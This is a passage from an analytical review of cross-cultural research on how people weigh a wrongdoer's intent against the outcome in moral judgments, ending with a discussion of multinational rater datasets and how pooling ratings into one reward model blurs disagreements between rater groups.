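| A foreman in a hurry causes a worker's injury | 69% | 89% | 91% |
| A driver hits a child who darts out between parked cars | 52% | not asked | 92% |
| A driver hits a woman on a pedestrian crossing | 76% | not asked | 100% |
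| A robber shoots a shopkeeper | 96% | not asked | 99% |

The widest gap, 40 points, is over the driver who hits the child, the story most like a pure accident. Wanting "something" to happen to the driver need not mean wanting punishment, so the gap may not reflect a Japanese preference for strict liability. When the researchers asked what should happen in the first four stories, about half of the Kanazawa residents who wanted something to happen to the foreman, the mother or the boy chose restitution, which meant an apology or, for the injured worker, payment of medical bills. No one in Detroit chose restitution. Americans who wanted consequences for the foreman mostly wanted a reprimand, demotion or dismissal.

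That zero is not fully reliable, because the American coders had a category for restitution in only one of the four stories, the one about the twins, and no answers were placed in it. Hamilton and colleagues therefore recounted every unclassifiable American answer as restitution, and a large gap remained. For the foreman, the figures would still be 55% against 16%. In the motorbike case, these Kanazawa residents would probably have liked answer C, repair without blame. A researcher who only asked them whether "something should be done" might have recorded them as choosing answer B.

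People can also be held responsible because of their role, even when they caused nothing. Columbia Business School's *Blame Game* describes a Japanese executive named Takagi who travelled the country to apologise to victims' families after an accident at his firm. The psychologist Michael Morris had found that East Asians are less likely than Americans to see a single individual as the cause of an outcome, and wondered why Japanese people still hold leaders morally responsible. One possible explanation, which fits the Detroit and Yokohama surveys, is that they see this responsibility as part of a leader's role.

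### Sentencing a robber

The robbery story gives the best numbers on intent and outcome. A man called Thomas Wilson robs a shop, the owner grabs at the gun, and it goes off, either by accident or because Wilson means to shoot. The owner is either injured or killed. Sanders and Hamilton (1992), in *Legal Cultures and Punishment Repertoires in Japan, Russia, and the United States*, added a survey from the Moscow region in 1990 and compared the average prison sentences that people proposed:

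| | Detroit | Yokohama | Moscow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun fires by accident | 19.8 years | 22.2 years | 11.4 years |
| Wilson shoots on purpose | 26.1 years | 30.9 years | 17.3 years |
| Owner is injured | 17.9 years | 15.9 years | 10.6 years |
| Owner dies | 28.8 years | 35.8 years | 18.8 years |

Intent added 6.3 years in Detroit, 8.7 in Yokohama and 5.9 in Moscow. The owner's death added 10.9, 19.9 and 8.2 years respectively. Intent had a similar effect in all three cities, but the death had a far larger effect in Yokohama. The effect of intent was 58% as large as that of the death in Detroit, 44% in Yokohama and 72% in Moscow.

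These ratios are not directly comparable with those for the French students or the Fijians. The shopkeeper is hurt in every version, so the outcomes range only from bad to worse, and Wilson is an armed robber even when the gun goes off by accident. The researchers also counted life imprisonment as 55 years and the death penalty as 56. Yokohama's average of 35.8 years when the shopkeeper died may therefore mean that many people there wanted a life sentence or worse, not that they all added two decades. Still, outcome outweighed intent in every city, including the American one, which fits Cushman's finding that outcomes matter more for punishment than for wrongness.

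The Muscovites' answers also show how unstable such weights are. Mental state significantly affected whether they wanted anything to happen to the mother or the foreman, but severity did not. In the same survey, severity strongly affected their judgments of the robber.

### The goal and the means

People in different countries may weigh the parts of intent differently. In *Effects of Culture and Gender on Judgments of Intent and Responsibility*, Plaks, Fortune and colleagues (2016) distinguish distal intent, having the goal in mind while acting, from proximal intent, carrying out the physical act with awareness and control. The two usually occur together, so the researchers wrote murder stories with odd twists to separate them.

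In the first, Barbara plans to poison her husband John at a restaurant. In one version her plan works. In another she is thinking about killing him but does not control how he dies, because he has a fatal allergic reaction to a different dish. In a third she deliberately pours the poison while thinking about something else. In the last she is not thinking about killing him and does not control how he dies. The participants were 156 students in Toronto and 203 in Changchun, in northern China.

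In a second study, 69 North Americans and 224 people from India, Pakistan and Bangladesh each read one version of a similar story about a man named Alex and his ex-girlfriend. They answered four questions about responsibility, intention and blame, and the researchers averaged the answers. The scale ran from 0 to 5 in the first study and from 0 to 6 in the second.

| Version | Canadians | Chinese | North Americans | South Asians |
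|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in mind, act controlled | 4.74 | 4.10 | 5.15 | 4.75 |
| Goal in mind only | 4.38 | 3.61 | 4.61 | 4.10 |
| Act controlled only | 3.73 | 4.19 | 3.52 | 4.25 |
| Neither | 3.70 | 2.50 | 3.38 | 3.86 |

The main finding is in the middle rows. Canadians and other North Americans condemned the killer more when only the goal was present than when only control was present, while Chinese and South Asian participants, if anything, did the reverse. Averaged over the table, the goal raised the Canadians' ratings by about 0.8 points and control raised them by 0.2. For the Chinese students, the figures were 0.5 and 1.1.

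The two studies agree less well than this suggests. The clear difference between countries was in how much control mattered in the first study, and in how much the goal mattered in the second. The direct comparison of the two middle rows was convincing only in the first. Plaks and colleagues call it significant in the second too, but their reported test statistic (F = 3.44) corresponds to a probability of about 0.065, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold. The bottom row is also puzzling, because Canadians were much harsher than the Chinese students on a killer with neither kind of intent, but North Americans were milder than South Asians.

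None of these deaths is an innocent accident, because the killer wanted the victim dead all along. An earlier experiment that Plaks and colleagues describe comes closer to testing one. Hindus and Protestants punished an intentional killing equally, but Hindus punished an unintentional killing more than Protestants did.

Collectivism, the tendency to see oneself as part of a group with duties to it, may explain only some of these differences. Plaks and colleagues found that participants who described themselves as more collectivist were more lenient when only the goal was present, and that collectivism statistically accounted for part of the gap between South Asians and North Americans. Ancestry seems a poor explanation, since 27% of the Toronto students were of East Asian origin and the sample as a whole still differed from the one in Changchun.

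American men and women showed a weaker form of the same divide. In a story about a man who runs over his uncle, men were harsher than women when only the goal was present (5.76 against 5.38 out of 6), and women were harsher when only the control was present (4.24 against 3.89). Praise followed the same pattern in a harmless story about a footballer who scores by luck. The researchers think this supports a cultural explanation, because earlier work had linked both women and Asian societies with interdependence. It could equally be a reason not to read too much into a difference of this size between two countries, since a similar one can be found within a single country.

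### Same verdict, different cause

In the summer of 2016, researchers stopped people on the streets of Seoul and Los Angeles and read them six stories about plainly unjust acts, such as theft, wife-beating and slander. *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* (Holbrook, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) analyses answers from 52 Koreans and 69 Americans. In one question, participants rated whether the act had happened because of the kind of person the man was (1) or his situation (9). The average rating was 3.40 in Los Angeles and 7.06 in Seoul.

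This gap is very large by the standards of psychology. In a randomly chosen pair with one person from each city, the Korean would attribute more of the cause to the situation about 99 times in 100. Part of the gap could come from a habit of answering. The Seoul participants' averages vary about as much as they would if each person's six answers were unrelated to one another, as though most people started from about 7 whatever the story.

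More surprisingly, this difference in how people explained the acts had little effect on how they judged them. Participants in Seoul and Los Angeles rated the acts almost equally wrong (2.01 and 1.98 on a nine-point scale) and expected about the same damage to the man's reputation. Within each city, people who blamed the situation more were not reliably more lenient.

People in the two cities differed on one of the six stories, in which a man hits a friend who has just injured him by accident. People in Seoul thought this less wrong than people in Los Angeles did, perhaps because they thought the accident gave him more of an excuse to be angry. But with six stories tested and no correction for multiple tests, a single difference could easily be chance.

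### Countries and individuals

Studies with more countries weaken the simple contrast between East and West. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) reports answers from 27,502 people in 45 countries about sacrificing one person to save several. The scenarios varied whether the agent had to use physical force on the victim, and whether the death was a means to the rescue or only a side effect. This second distinction uses a narrower sense of "intention" than the one used so far. In Eastern, Southern and Western countries alike, people found the sacrifice less acceptable when it took physical force.

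Western participants objected especially when an action involved both force and intention. It is unclear whether this also holds in Eastern countries, because the main test included only 323 Eastern participants, compared with 2,971 Western ones, after the researchers excluded people who already knew the dilemma or failed attention checks. The researchers had predicted that force and intention would matter more in collectivist cultures, but they found no strong link between collectivism and these judgments.

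Chinese participants can also appear to weigh intent more heavily than outcome. Li, Xiao and Sun (2025), in *Which Matters More*, gave 623 of them six stories in the usual four combinations of intent and outcome. Participants' judgements of how bad the intention was predicted their blame much better than their judgements of how bad the outcome was (standardised coefficients of 0.70 and 0.26). In further experiments, participants who imagined themselves as the victim prioritised the outcome, while those judging on someone else's behalf prioritised the intention. Severe harm also weakened the link between intention and blame, at least when the victim was someone else. A rater who imagines that the motorbike is her own may therefore judge the cousin differently from one who imagines that it belongs to a stranger.

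Comparing differences between countries with differences between individuals requires many people from each country and several judgments per person. In *Does it matter who harmed whom?*, McKee, Kim and colleagues (2023) asked 6,354 people in Brazil, China, South Korea, Romania, Britain and the United States to rate how wrong various harmful acts were, from 1 to 100. They did not vary intent, so the results show how severely people judge harm in general. For insults and other emotional harm, Brazilians were the harshest, and China and the United States tied as the most lenient, about 15 points lower. For physical harm, China was about 16 points below Brazil, but the United States was only 7.5 points below.

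Country, together with who harmed whom and how close the rater felt to them, explained 9% of the variation in ratings of emotional harm and 13% for physical harm. Adding stable differences between individuals, which explained more than all of these factors combined, raised the figures to 25% and 41%. Most of the variation remained unexplained, and some of it was due to the particular stories. The country effects may partly reflect who took part. The Brazilians were mostly young women recruited through advertisements aimed at university students, while the Americans and Chinese came from commercial survey panels and were about ten years older.

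In the intent studies, the groups in the two middle rows of the Plaks table differ by roughly 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random member of the harsher group would give a higher rating than a random member of the other group between 62% and 70% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. For American men and women, the range is about 57% to 62%. Americans also differ by religion. Plaks and colleagues cite a finding that Protestants condemn merely having immoral thoughts more than Jews do, though both groups condemn intentional wrongs equally.

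Education may matter too. In 1993 Hamilton and Sanders ran new surveys in Washington, Tokyo and Moscow about wrongdoing inside companies. *Distributing Responsibility for Wrongdoing Inside Corporate Hierarchies* (1996) reports that employees' actions and positions both affected how much responsibility people assigned them. In *Corporate Crime through Citizens' Eyes* (1996), Hamilton and Sanders found that the facts of the case mattered most and the social background of the person judging came second, and that education had a stronger influence than class.

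### What to expect of online raters

The sample most like a pool of online raters comes from Plaks and colleagues, who meant to recruit 300 North Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, but forgot to restrict the location. About three-quarters of the participants they could classify were South Asian. Although all the participants worked in English for 50 cents, they still differed in how they weighed intent.

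On this evidence, the judgments of raters from different industrialised countries should overlap heavily. Knowing that a rater lives in India rather than Canada would do little to predict her verdict on one case, although a modest average difference could show up over thousands of comparisons. Raters seem more likely to disagree about what should happen next than about whether the act was wrong, because Japanese and American survey respondents differed most on apology and repair, while respondents in Seoul and Los Angeles barely differed on wrongness. Even the disagreement about what should happen next might shrink if raters choose between ready-made answers. Detroit residents did not think of restitution when asked an open question, but they might well have picked answer C if offered it.

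The samples limit these expectations. The Chinese students all came from one lecture at one university, and South Asians who take surveys in English may judge more like North Americans than their neighbours do, in which case the real gap would be larger. The city surveys avoid that problem, but the people of Detroit and Yokohama answered them almost fifty years ago. In 1992, Sanders and Hamilton supposed that such values change only slowly, and they hoped to test this by repeating at least one of the stories.

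## Explanations for the variation, and whether it lies in cultures or situations

Yasawans gave intent less weight than Indo-Fijians living in the same country did, and residents of Kanazawa wanted apologies and repair where residents of Detroit wanted reprimands. Two broad hypotheses could explain such differences. The first, which Barrett and Saxe call the cultural main effect hypothesis, is that a whole society gives mental states more or less weight in all its moral judgments because of its family structure or its beliefs about the mind. Barrett and Saxe defend the second, contextual variability, which holds that in every society the weight of mental states depends on the situation and the purpose of the judgment. If there is a main effect, you can predict how a group will judge a poisoning from how it judges theft, but if the variation is contextual, its judgments of theft may be a poor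 guide.

### Kinship

Clark Barrett also co-wrote the best-developed case for a main effect. In *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment* (2020), Curtin, Barrett and colleagues proposed that people rely less on intentions where kinship intensity is high, meaning that extended family ties strongly organise marriage, residence and obligation. In such places people may marry their cousins, live with one spouse's relatives, own land as a clan and have a duty to avenge a murdered kinsman. Where kinship intensity is lowest, couples set up their own homes and choose their friends and business partners from a wide pool of strangers.

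The team offered three reasons why kinship might matter:

- **Choosing partners.** It takes effort to work out what someone is thinking, and the effort pays only if it improves predictions. Where everyone shares relatives and rules, even a man inclined to steal will probably behave, because his whole network depends on him and watches him. Where people deal with strangers, his character tells them more.
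- **Keeping the peace.** Suppose a man from one clan kills a man from another. The clans can agree that he did it, but his own clan is sure it was an accident, the victim's clan is sure it was murder, and nobody nearby is neutral. If custom sets the same payment either way, they have one less thing to fight about.
- **Judging outsiders.** People may find strangers' minds harder to read everywhere, but draw a sharper line between insiders and outsiders where kinship is intense. They would then weigh a cousin's intentions and ignore a stranger's.

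These reasons could all be true, but they predict different things. For example, if the difficulty of judging outsiders were the only reason, the effect of kinship intensity should disappear when the wrongdoer is a close relative. Curtin and colleagues had no data on social distance, so they could test only the prediction that all three reasons share, that the effect of intent should shrink as kinship intensity rises.

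Barrett and Saxe began with old ethnographies, collecting 4,706 paragraphs from an electronic archive covering 146 societies. Two people coded each society for strict liability, which was clearly present in 16 of the 38 societies with enough information, absent in 12, and partial or uncertain in 10. The 16 include foragers, herders and farmers from several continents. Among the Suku of the Congo, the penalty for a killing was two slaves whether it was planned or accidental. The coders also looked for collective guilt, where a whole family or clan answers for what one member did. By Barrett and Saxe's count, it was present in 45 of the 71 societies with enough information on that question.

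Strict liability was evidently common, but three quarters of the cases concerned a death, and some societies classified as having it still treated accidents more leniently. Curtin and colleagues count the Northern Paiute of the United States among the 16, but the ethnographer they quote adds that families were more likely to accept payment for an accidental killing than for a murder. Kinship also did not clearly predict which societies had strict liability. The odds were 1.4 times as high for each standard deviation increase on the kinship scale, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.66 to 3.2, so the true odds could be a third lower or about three times as high.

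The experimental evidence is better. Curtin and colleagues reanalysed the ratings that Barrett's team published in 2016 for ten societies. An ethnographer at each site, who did not know the hypothesis, answered questions about practices such as cousin marriage, polygamy and clan ownership of land. Three coders turned the answers into a kinship score. The table gives the effect of intent on condemnation, in standard deviations, for societies with weaker, average and stronger kinship. The outer columns are for kinship scores one standard deviation below and above the average, and are calculated from the team's reported coefficients.

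| Story | Weaker kinship | Average | Stronger kinship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 1.47 | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| Hitting | 1.11 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Poisoning | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Forbidden food | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

In every row, intent matters less where kinship is stronger, though for forbidden food the difference could be due to chance. In the hitting story, people condemned deliberate punches about equally at every level of kinship, but tended to condemn less intentional ones more in societies with stronger kinship. Excuses such as self-defence and necessity also reduced condemnation less in those societies.

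Ten societies are very few for this purpose. The statistical model let average severity, but not the effect of intent, vary by society, so it treated 1,279 ratings as evidence about a pattern across only ten societies. The published intervals are probably too narrow. The team also registered its prediction only after some preliminary analysis, although it then recoded the kinship data and reran the analysis.

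Some individual societies also fit the kinship explanation poorly. The Himba have less intensive kinship than the Yasawans, but in the 2016 analysis neither group showed a significant effect of intent. The Sursurunga are near the top of the kinship scale with the Yasawans, and Curtin and colleagues describe both as judging deliberate and accidental wrongs about equally. Yet the difference they report between the two kinds of wrong is 0.08 standard deviations for the Yasawans and 0.85 for the Sursurunga, compared with 1.35 in Los Angeles. Either the Sursurunga figure is a misprint or strong kinship can coexist with considerable attention to intent.

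City life cannot explain the pattern instead of kinship, because nine of the ten sites are rural and the result hardly changes without Los Angeles. Schooling also seems an unlikely explanation, since Yasawans typically spend nine years in school, while the Hadza and Himba rarely spend more than two or three. But kinship is associated with many other features of a society, and these data don't show that it is the cause.

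### Reminding people of thoughts

Family ties alone do not easily explain the variation, because Indo-Fijians also depend on their relatives yet weigh intent far more heavily than Yasawans do. Indo-Fijian kinship may be less intense than Yasawan kinship, though Curtin and colleagues did not score it. McNamara and colleagues point to another difference between the groups, that only the Yasawans have a norm of opacity of mind.

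Such a norm could work by drawing attention away from mental states. Among the Bosavi of Papua New Guinea, according to Curtin and colleagues, adults correct children who talk about what someone feels, and restate the feeling as something visible, such as crying instead of sadness. People who grow up this way might understand intentions but seldom think of them when they judge an act. If so, reminding them to consider intentions should change their judgments.

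McNamara and colleagues tried this with 72 Yasawans and 132 Canadian students. Before some stories, participants listed up to five thoughts that God would or would not want them to have, and said whether God might reward or punish them for those thoughts. Before other stories, they answered the same questions about actions. The Yasawans judged one story a day for four days, and also answered the questions about local ancestor spirits.

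After the questions about thoughts, Yasawans rated failed attempts 0.65 points more deserving of punishment than accidents. They also rated failed attempts 0.37 points worse, though that difference could be due to chance. After the questions about actions, they rated accidents 0.51 points worse than failed attempts, but about equally deserving of punishment. The Canadians' answers did not clearly change.

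The published differences also yield intent and outcome weights, by the same calculation as for the team's first study:

| Yasawans' ratings | Intent weight | Outcome weight |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad, after thinking about actions | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Good or bad, after thinking about thoughts | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Reward or punish, after thinking about actions | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Reward or punish, after thinking about thoughts | 1.6 | 1.0 |

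The reminder mostly reduced the weight Yasawans gave to outcome, and did less to increase the weight they gave to intent. They became less inclined to excuse a man because his plan had failed. In their ratings of good and bad, the same villagers moved from favouring outcome to favouring intent within a few days, which is hard to explain if culture fixes that weighting.

The experiment was small, with only about three dozen Yasawan ratings for each combination of story type and reminder, and it had no group without a reminder. Yasawans responded differently from Canadians when rating how bad an act was, but the difference was not significant for punishment.

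Curtin and colleagues also argue that a reminder would probably have changed nothing if Yasawans had privately weighed intentions all along and merely kept quiet about them. That doesn't quite follow. An interviewer who has just asked which thoughts God punishes has also shown that thoughts are an acceptable subject, so a polite villager might then feel free to say what she had always believed.

Most Yasawans are Protestants, and Protestant teaching holds that a thought can be a sin. In *God's mind on morality*, McNamara and colleagues asked whether this teaching had changed how indigenous Fijians judge. When 108 of them listed what God likes and dislikes, about a quarter of the items included a word for a person's spirit or character, compared with 2% for ancestor spirits and 4% for the police. So these Fijians associate God with people's inner lives.

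In the stories, however, Yasawans expected God to punish more when the harm was worse, and the agent's intention made no detectable difference. North Americans expected God to punish according to intent, and Indo-Fijians according to both intent and harm. Each group expected God to judge much as its own members did.

Reminding Yasawans of thoughts again mainly affected how much weight they gave to outcomes. Each extra point of perceived harm added 0.41 points to the punishment they expected from God after they had thought about actions, but 0.14 after they had thought about thoughts. The agent's intention still had no detectable effect, so the reminder doesn't simply make Yasawans judge as Westerners do.

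### Will not, should not, cannot

Barrett and Saxe divide explanations for a main effect into three claims: that people in some societies will not, should not, or cannot consider mental states. Curtin's point about choosing partners is a "will not" explanation, in which people don't consider mental states because it isn't worth the effort. Opacity of mind is usually a "should not" explanation, since people consider it rude to pry. In the "cannot" explanation, mind-reading is a cultural invention that is effortless for people who grew up with it and absent elsewhere.

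The "cannot" explanation is the easiest to reject. Yasawans recognise deliberate acts when interviewers ask about them, and judge intentional harm more severely than accidents. Barrett and Saxe argue that in the other two explanations, researchers have mistaken special cases for general rules. Strict liability mostly concerns killings, and often the compensation that follows them. A payment can compensate a family for its loss without implying that anyone is guilty.

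Barrett and Saxe illustrate this with two societies from Curtin's list. Curtin and colleagues classed the Igbo of Nigeria as an intermediate case because some Igbo communities punished accidental killing and murder alike. Barrett and Saxe cite another writer, who reports that Igbos distinguish murder from manslaughter and negotiate the consequences according to the circumstances and the parties' history. Curtin's entry already contains some of this, noting that an accidental killer might be allowed home after twenty-eight days if he offered a sacrifice. According to the same entry, other communities made no distinction because they believed that a man who killed by accident must earlier have committed an abomination against Ala, the earth deity. Those communities did care whether the killer was guilty of something, and they took the accident as proof that he was.

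Barrett and Saxe's reply about the Gikuyu of Kenya is weaker. Curtin and colleagues classed the Gikuyu as having strict liability because their council was mainly concerned that one man had taken another's life, not with his motive. Barrett and Saxe respond that Gikuyu morality prizes the personal qualities of honesty, generosity, justice, courage and temperance. But a community can admire courage and still demand the same payment for every death. The list of virtues shows only that Gikuyu people consider character in other settings. That is enough to refute a main effect on every moral judgment, though Curtin and colleagues never claimed one, and they warn that their survey cannot support conclusions about all moral judgments.

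Barrett and Saxe also doubt that opacity norms mean what they seem to mean. Among the Ku Waru of highland Papua New Guinea, people in legal disputes insist that only God can know why someone did wrong. Parents there mention specific beliefs and desires to their children much less often than North American parents, but they talk about lying and deceit much more. Alan Rumsey, the anthropologist who studied them, concluded that the norm is a warning against trusting what people say about their own intentions. If he is right, a Ku Waru judge might reject the excuse "I didn't mean to" because she is thinking hard about the speaker's mind and suspects a lie.

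Americans also ignore intent in some situations. The owner of a wild animal is liable for the injuries it causes, and ignorance is no defence. Americans without legal training disregard intent when they judge someone who broke a speed limit or an age-of-consent law, but not when they judge reckless driving or sexual battery. American students hold a truck driver who hits a cyclist more liable if he was driving for a business.

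Barrett and Saxe also make a less convincing statistical argument. They note that in the 2016 data, the effect of intent varied about as much between societies as between stories, while the interaction between society and story explained about twice as much variation. But that interaction concerns how severely each society judged each story overall. It could be large because one society thinks theft is worse than poisoning and another thinks the reverse, even if both give intent the same weight. Better evidence for Barrett and Saxe's view is that, in the same study, the effect of intent varied a lot between societies for theft but hardly at all for food taboos.

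### Incest in Madagascar

Some Malagasy informants excused people who commit incest unknowingly, even though Malagasy beliefs about incest look like the clearest case of ignoring intent. Villagers expect catastrophe whether or not the pair knew they were related. Astuti and Bloch told a couple of their informants about a brother and sister who were separated at birth, met as adults and slept together. The informants said the two were not at fault, because they didn't know, but that terrible misfortune would still strike their children and families. Villagers even judge how serious a case of incest was by how much damage followed.

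Astuti and Bloch think that people are considering both who deserves blame, for which knowledge matters, and what would happen to a society that permitted incest. They think that prospect is so alarming that blame no longer seems relevant.

Sousa and Swiney (2016), in *Intentionality, Morality, and the Incest Taboo in Madagascar*, suggest a simpler explanation, that "incest brings disaster" may only be a belief about cause and effect. The Malagasy verb for committing incest literally means causing a calamity. Similarly, a man who shoots at a bottle and kills a passer-by has caused a death just as surely as a man who aimed at the victim, and anyone can say so without making a moral judgment. Even the duty to share in the costly rituals afterwards could resemble the duty people feel to help after a hurricane.

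They add that the evidence needed to settle the matter is missing, because Astuti and Bloch do not report whether villagers thought that a couple who knew they were related owed more towards the rituals than a couple who didn't. If villagers did think this, intent would matter to repair after all. The case is therefore weak evidence of how much weight Malagasy people give to intent, but it shows how easily a belief about causes can be mistaken for a rule about blame.

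Ancestral taboos, such as a family's ban on eating pork, fall between incest and everyday wrongs in how much intent matters. Astuti asked fifteen adults about an abandoned baby whose adoptive parents know nothing of his birth family's food taboos. Twelve said the taboos would not affect him, because he would not know about them. But people also believe that if someone breaks certain taboos at sea, even unknowingly, the canoe that carried him will never catch a turtle again, whoever owns it. These beliefs all come from the same group of communities, so a single intent weight for "the Malagasy" would be wrong for most of them.

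### Who did it, what they did, and why anyone is judging

Barrett and Saxe claim that this kind of variation is similar everywhere. They predict that mental states will matter less when a group is responsible, when the act was dangerous in itself or broke a taboo about food or sex, and when the judgment is meant to restore peace. Mental states should matter more when people judge a competent individual of high status, and when they want to express indignation.

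The purpose of the judgment is the most useful factor for explaining the evidence so far. Among the Enga of Papua New Guinea, village courts settle disputes between neighbours by setting compensation, which relatives usually help to pay. The courts ignore intentions after an accident or a first offence. But relatives don't help repeat offenders, and the courts send serious or repeated cases to the formal justice system, where lawyers argue about intent. American civil law makes a similar distinction. Compensatory damages cover the victim's loss and don't require bad intent, while punitive damages are for people who behaved with something like reckless indifference. Kanazawa residents who wanted a foreman to apologise and pay the medical bills may have been deciding how to make up for the harm, while Detroit residents who wanted him demoted may have been deciding how to punish him.

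The claim about taboos has weaker support. Kupfer and colleagues report that early studies found people less sensitive to intent when they judged disgusting acts than when they judged harmful ones. In newer experiments, researchers gave participants equally clear information about intent in both cases, and the difference disappeared, including in Iran, where purity is an important moral value. The small effect of intent in the forbidden-food story may therefore have other causes, such as Los Angeles participants seeing nothing wrong with the act.

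Kupfer and colleagues go further than Barrett and Saxe by trying to explain why the situation matters. They propose that people look for evidence about a wrongdoer's mind when the expected benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and then decide how much that evidence should count. The benefits include finding trustworthy partners and avoiding needless quarrels, while the drawbacks include mental effort and the risk of being fooled. When people cannot change partners, deterrence becomes more important, and punishing every harm, whatever the intent, may deter well enough. Scarcity and danger should also shift judgments toward outcomes.

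Some good evidence supports this account. People distracted by a second task can still tell an accident from deliberate harm, but they condemn the accident more harshly than they otherwise would. Recognising an intention and giving it weight are therefore separate steps, and Yasawans too can do the first without doing much of the second. Among the Turkana of East Africa, when someone is accused of deserting a cattle raid, people discuss his motives, such as cowardice, before they punish him. They evidently think this is worth the effort, despite their strong kinship ties.

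This account is weak because researchers can nearly always find a cost or benefit that explains a result after they have seen it. For example, people cannot replace their relatives, so they gain little by studying a relative's intentions, and the account predicts that outcomes will matter more when a relative does wrong. But people also want to stay on good terms with relatives, which gives them a reason to look for excuses, so the account can also predict the opposite. Kupfer and colleagues expect the search for excuses to have the stronger effect, but acknowledge that few studies have tested this directly. To test the account properly, researchers would have to measure the costs and benefits before they collect the judgments.

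### What each view gets right

This evidence rules out a main effect in the literal sense, one that covers all of a society's moral judgments. People accepted self-defence and necessity as excuses in every society where Barrett's team asked about them. Malagasy villagers treat a deliberately broken bucket differently from an accidentally broken one. A few questions about thoughts changed how Yasawans judged failed attempts compared with accidents. Kinship intensity is the best predictor of a main effect so far, but the change in the effect of intent associated with it is nearly five times as large for theft as for forbidden food.

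A weaker main effect of culture is still plausible. McNamara and colleagues used six kinds of wrongdoing in their first Fijian study, from hitting to failures of cooperation, and report that each group's general balance between intent and outcome held across all of them. If the Yasawans' emphasis on outcomes were only a response to particular situations, it should have varied between a theft and a broken social taboo. Barrett and Saxe could reply that the same sort of interviewer told all six stories and asked the same questions, so the purpose of the judgment never changed. They also accept that cultures differ, and expect some situations to be more common in some places and people to disagree about what counts as dangerous or careless.

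The contextual view fits comparisons between industrialised countries better. Intent raised the robber's sentence at least as much in Yokohama as in Detroit, although Curtin and colleagues suggest that kinship in Japan weakened only recently, which would predict less attention to intent there than in the United States. The two countries differed more clearly over what should happen after a harm.

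### One number per country, or many

Suppose engineers wanted to predict how people in different countries will rate a story. If country had only a main effect, they could estimate an intent effect for each kind of wrong and shift them all by one number per country. With contextual variability, they would need a separate intent effect for each combination of country, type of harm and purpose of judgment.

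Curtin's figures allow a rough estimate of the error in the simpler, one-number model. Averaged over the four stories, the effect of intent is 0.30 larger in a society one standard deviation lower on the kinship scale. For such a society, the model would predict an effect of 1.24 for theft and 0.56 for forbidden food, whereas the separate estimates are 1.47 and 0.37. The model would therefore underestimate the effect for theft and overestimate it for forbidden food, each by about 0.2 standard deviations, which some engineers might accept.

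Leaving out the purpose of the judgment could do more damage. Many of the Kanazawa residents who wanted something done about the foreman wanted only an apology or repair. If the engineers took their answers to mean that people in Japan give little weight to intent, their model would lean towards full liability in the motorbike case.

The fuller model needs far more data. With twenty countries, four types of harm and four purposes (judging wrongness, blame, punishment and repair), it has 320 intent weights to estimate instead of 20. Barrett's team recruited 322 people in ten societies and still had only about sixteen ratings per society for each story at each level of intent. To help with combinations that have few ratings, engineers could start every weight at the overall average and move it only as far as the ratings justify. They would also have to ask raters whether they were judging wrongness,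 blame, punishment or repair, because a click on the better answer doesn't show this.

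## What a reward model learns from pooled ratings

Engineers need ratings from many countries and a record of who gave each one to estimate intent weights for each country. A few public datasets now include both. In standard training, however, developers pool the ratings by fitting one reward model to everyone's comparisons, without giving raters' identities as input.

### The raters and their task

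*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) reports ratings from English speakers recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Participants typically held six conversations with chatbots: two about anything they liked, two about something that mattered to them, and two about something people in their own community would argue over. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers wanted people's own opinions, so they gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good.

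Community Alignment, the dataset introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), is larger and mostly not in English. Its raters chose the best of four answers and often explained why. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked each participant how offensive they found 40 social media comments, so the dataset contains no chatbot answers.

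| | PRISM | Community Alignment | D3CODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 3,603 in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | 4,309 in 21 countries |
| Source of raters | Prolific | Data-labelling platform | Online survey panel |
| Language | 99% English | 66% French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi | English only |
| Size | 27,172 comparisons | 233,319 comparisons | 4,554 comments |
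| Raters per item | One | Ten or more on 2,582 prompts | At least three from each of eight regions |
| Information on raters | Age, gender, education, religion, countries of birth and residence, values in their own words | Age, gender, ethnicity, reasons for 44% of choices | Age, gender, social status, answers to a questionnaire on moral values |

PRISM's participants come from 75 countries, but Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) point out in *PLURAL* that over 65% are white and over 40% come from Britain or the United States. For their own dataset, which covers 20 countries, language models generated about 500,000 synthetic preferences from 2,000 people's replies to a values survey. None of those people rated a chatbot's answer. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) covers 22 Arab League countries, and human annotators checked which behaviour counts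 as culturally appropriate in each.

None of these datasets seems to separate intent from outcome, since their published descriptions mention no matched cases in which only the agent's intention or only the result changes. PRISM participants picked their own topics, so some probably asked about blame, but only one person rated the answers to each question. Community Alignment has many raters per prompt, but it was designed to study other differences, such as religious versus secular values and the individual versus the group. No published study appears to have measured intent and outcome weights in multinational preference data, so for now any example of how pooling treats disagreements about fault has to use invented numbers.

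Raters can also choose only among the answers they see. Zhang and colleagues asked a model everyday questions and sampled four answers to each in the usual way. Only 15% of these sets contained an answer that expressed traditional values. When the researchers asked the model for four answers that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. If all four answers about the wrecked motorbike excuse the cousin, a rater who thinks he should pay can only pick the wording she dislikes least, and her choice will count as support for excusing him.

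### Two groups, one score

Now suppose that raters do get to compare answer A, which excuses the cousin, with answer B, which holds him fully liable. Lenient raters make up 80% of the pool and choose A with probability 0.8. Strict raters make up the other 20% and choose A with probability 0.2. The reward model sees only the combined rate:

Pooled rate for A = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Score gap = ln(0.68 / 0.32) = 0.75

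A reward model fitted only to the lenient raters would score A 1.39 higher than the alternative, while one fitted only to the strict raters would score it 1.39 lower. The pooled model predicts that every rater picks A 68% of the time, but no rater actually picks it at that rate.

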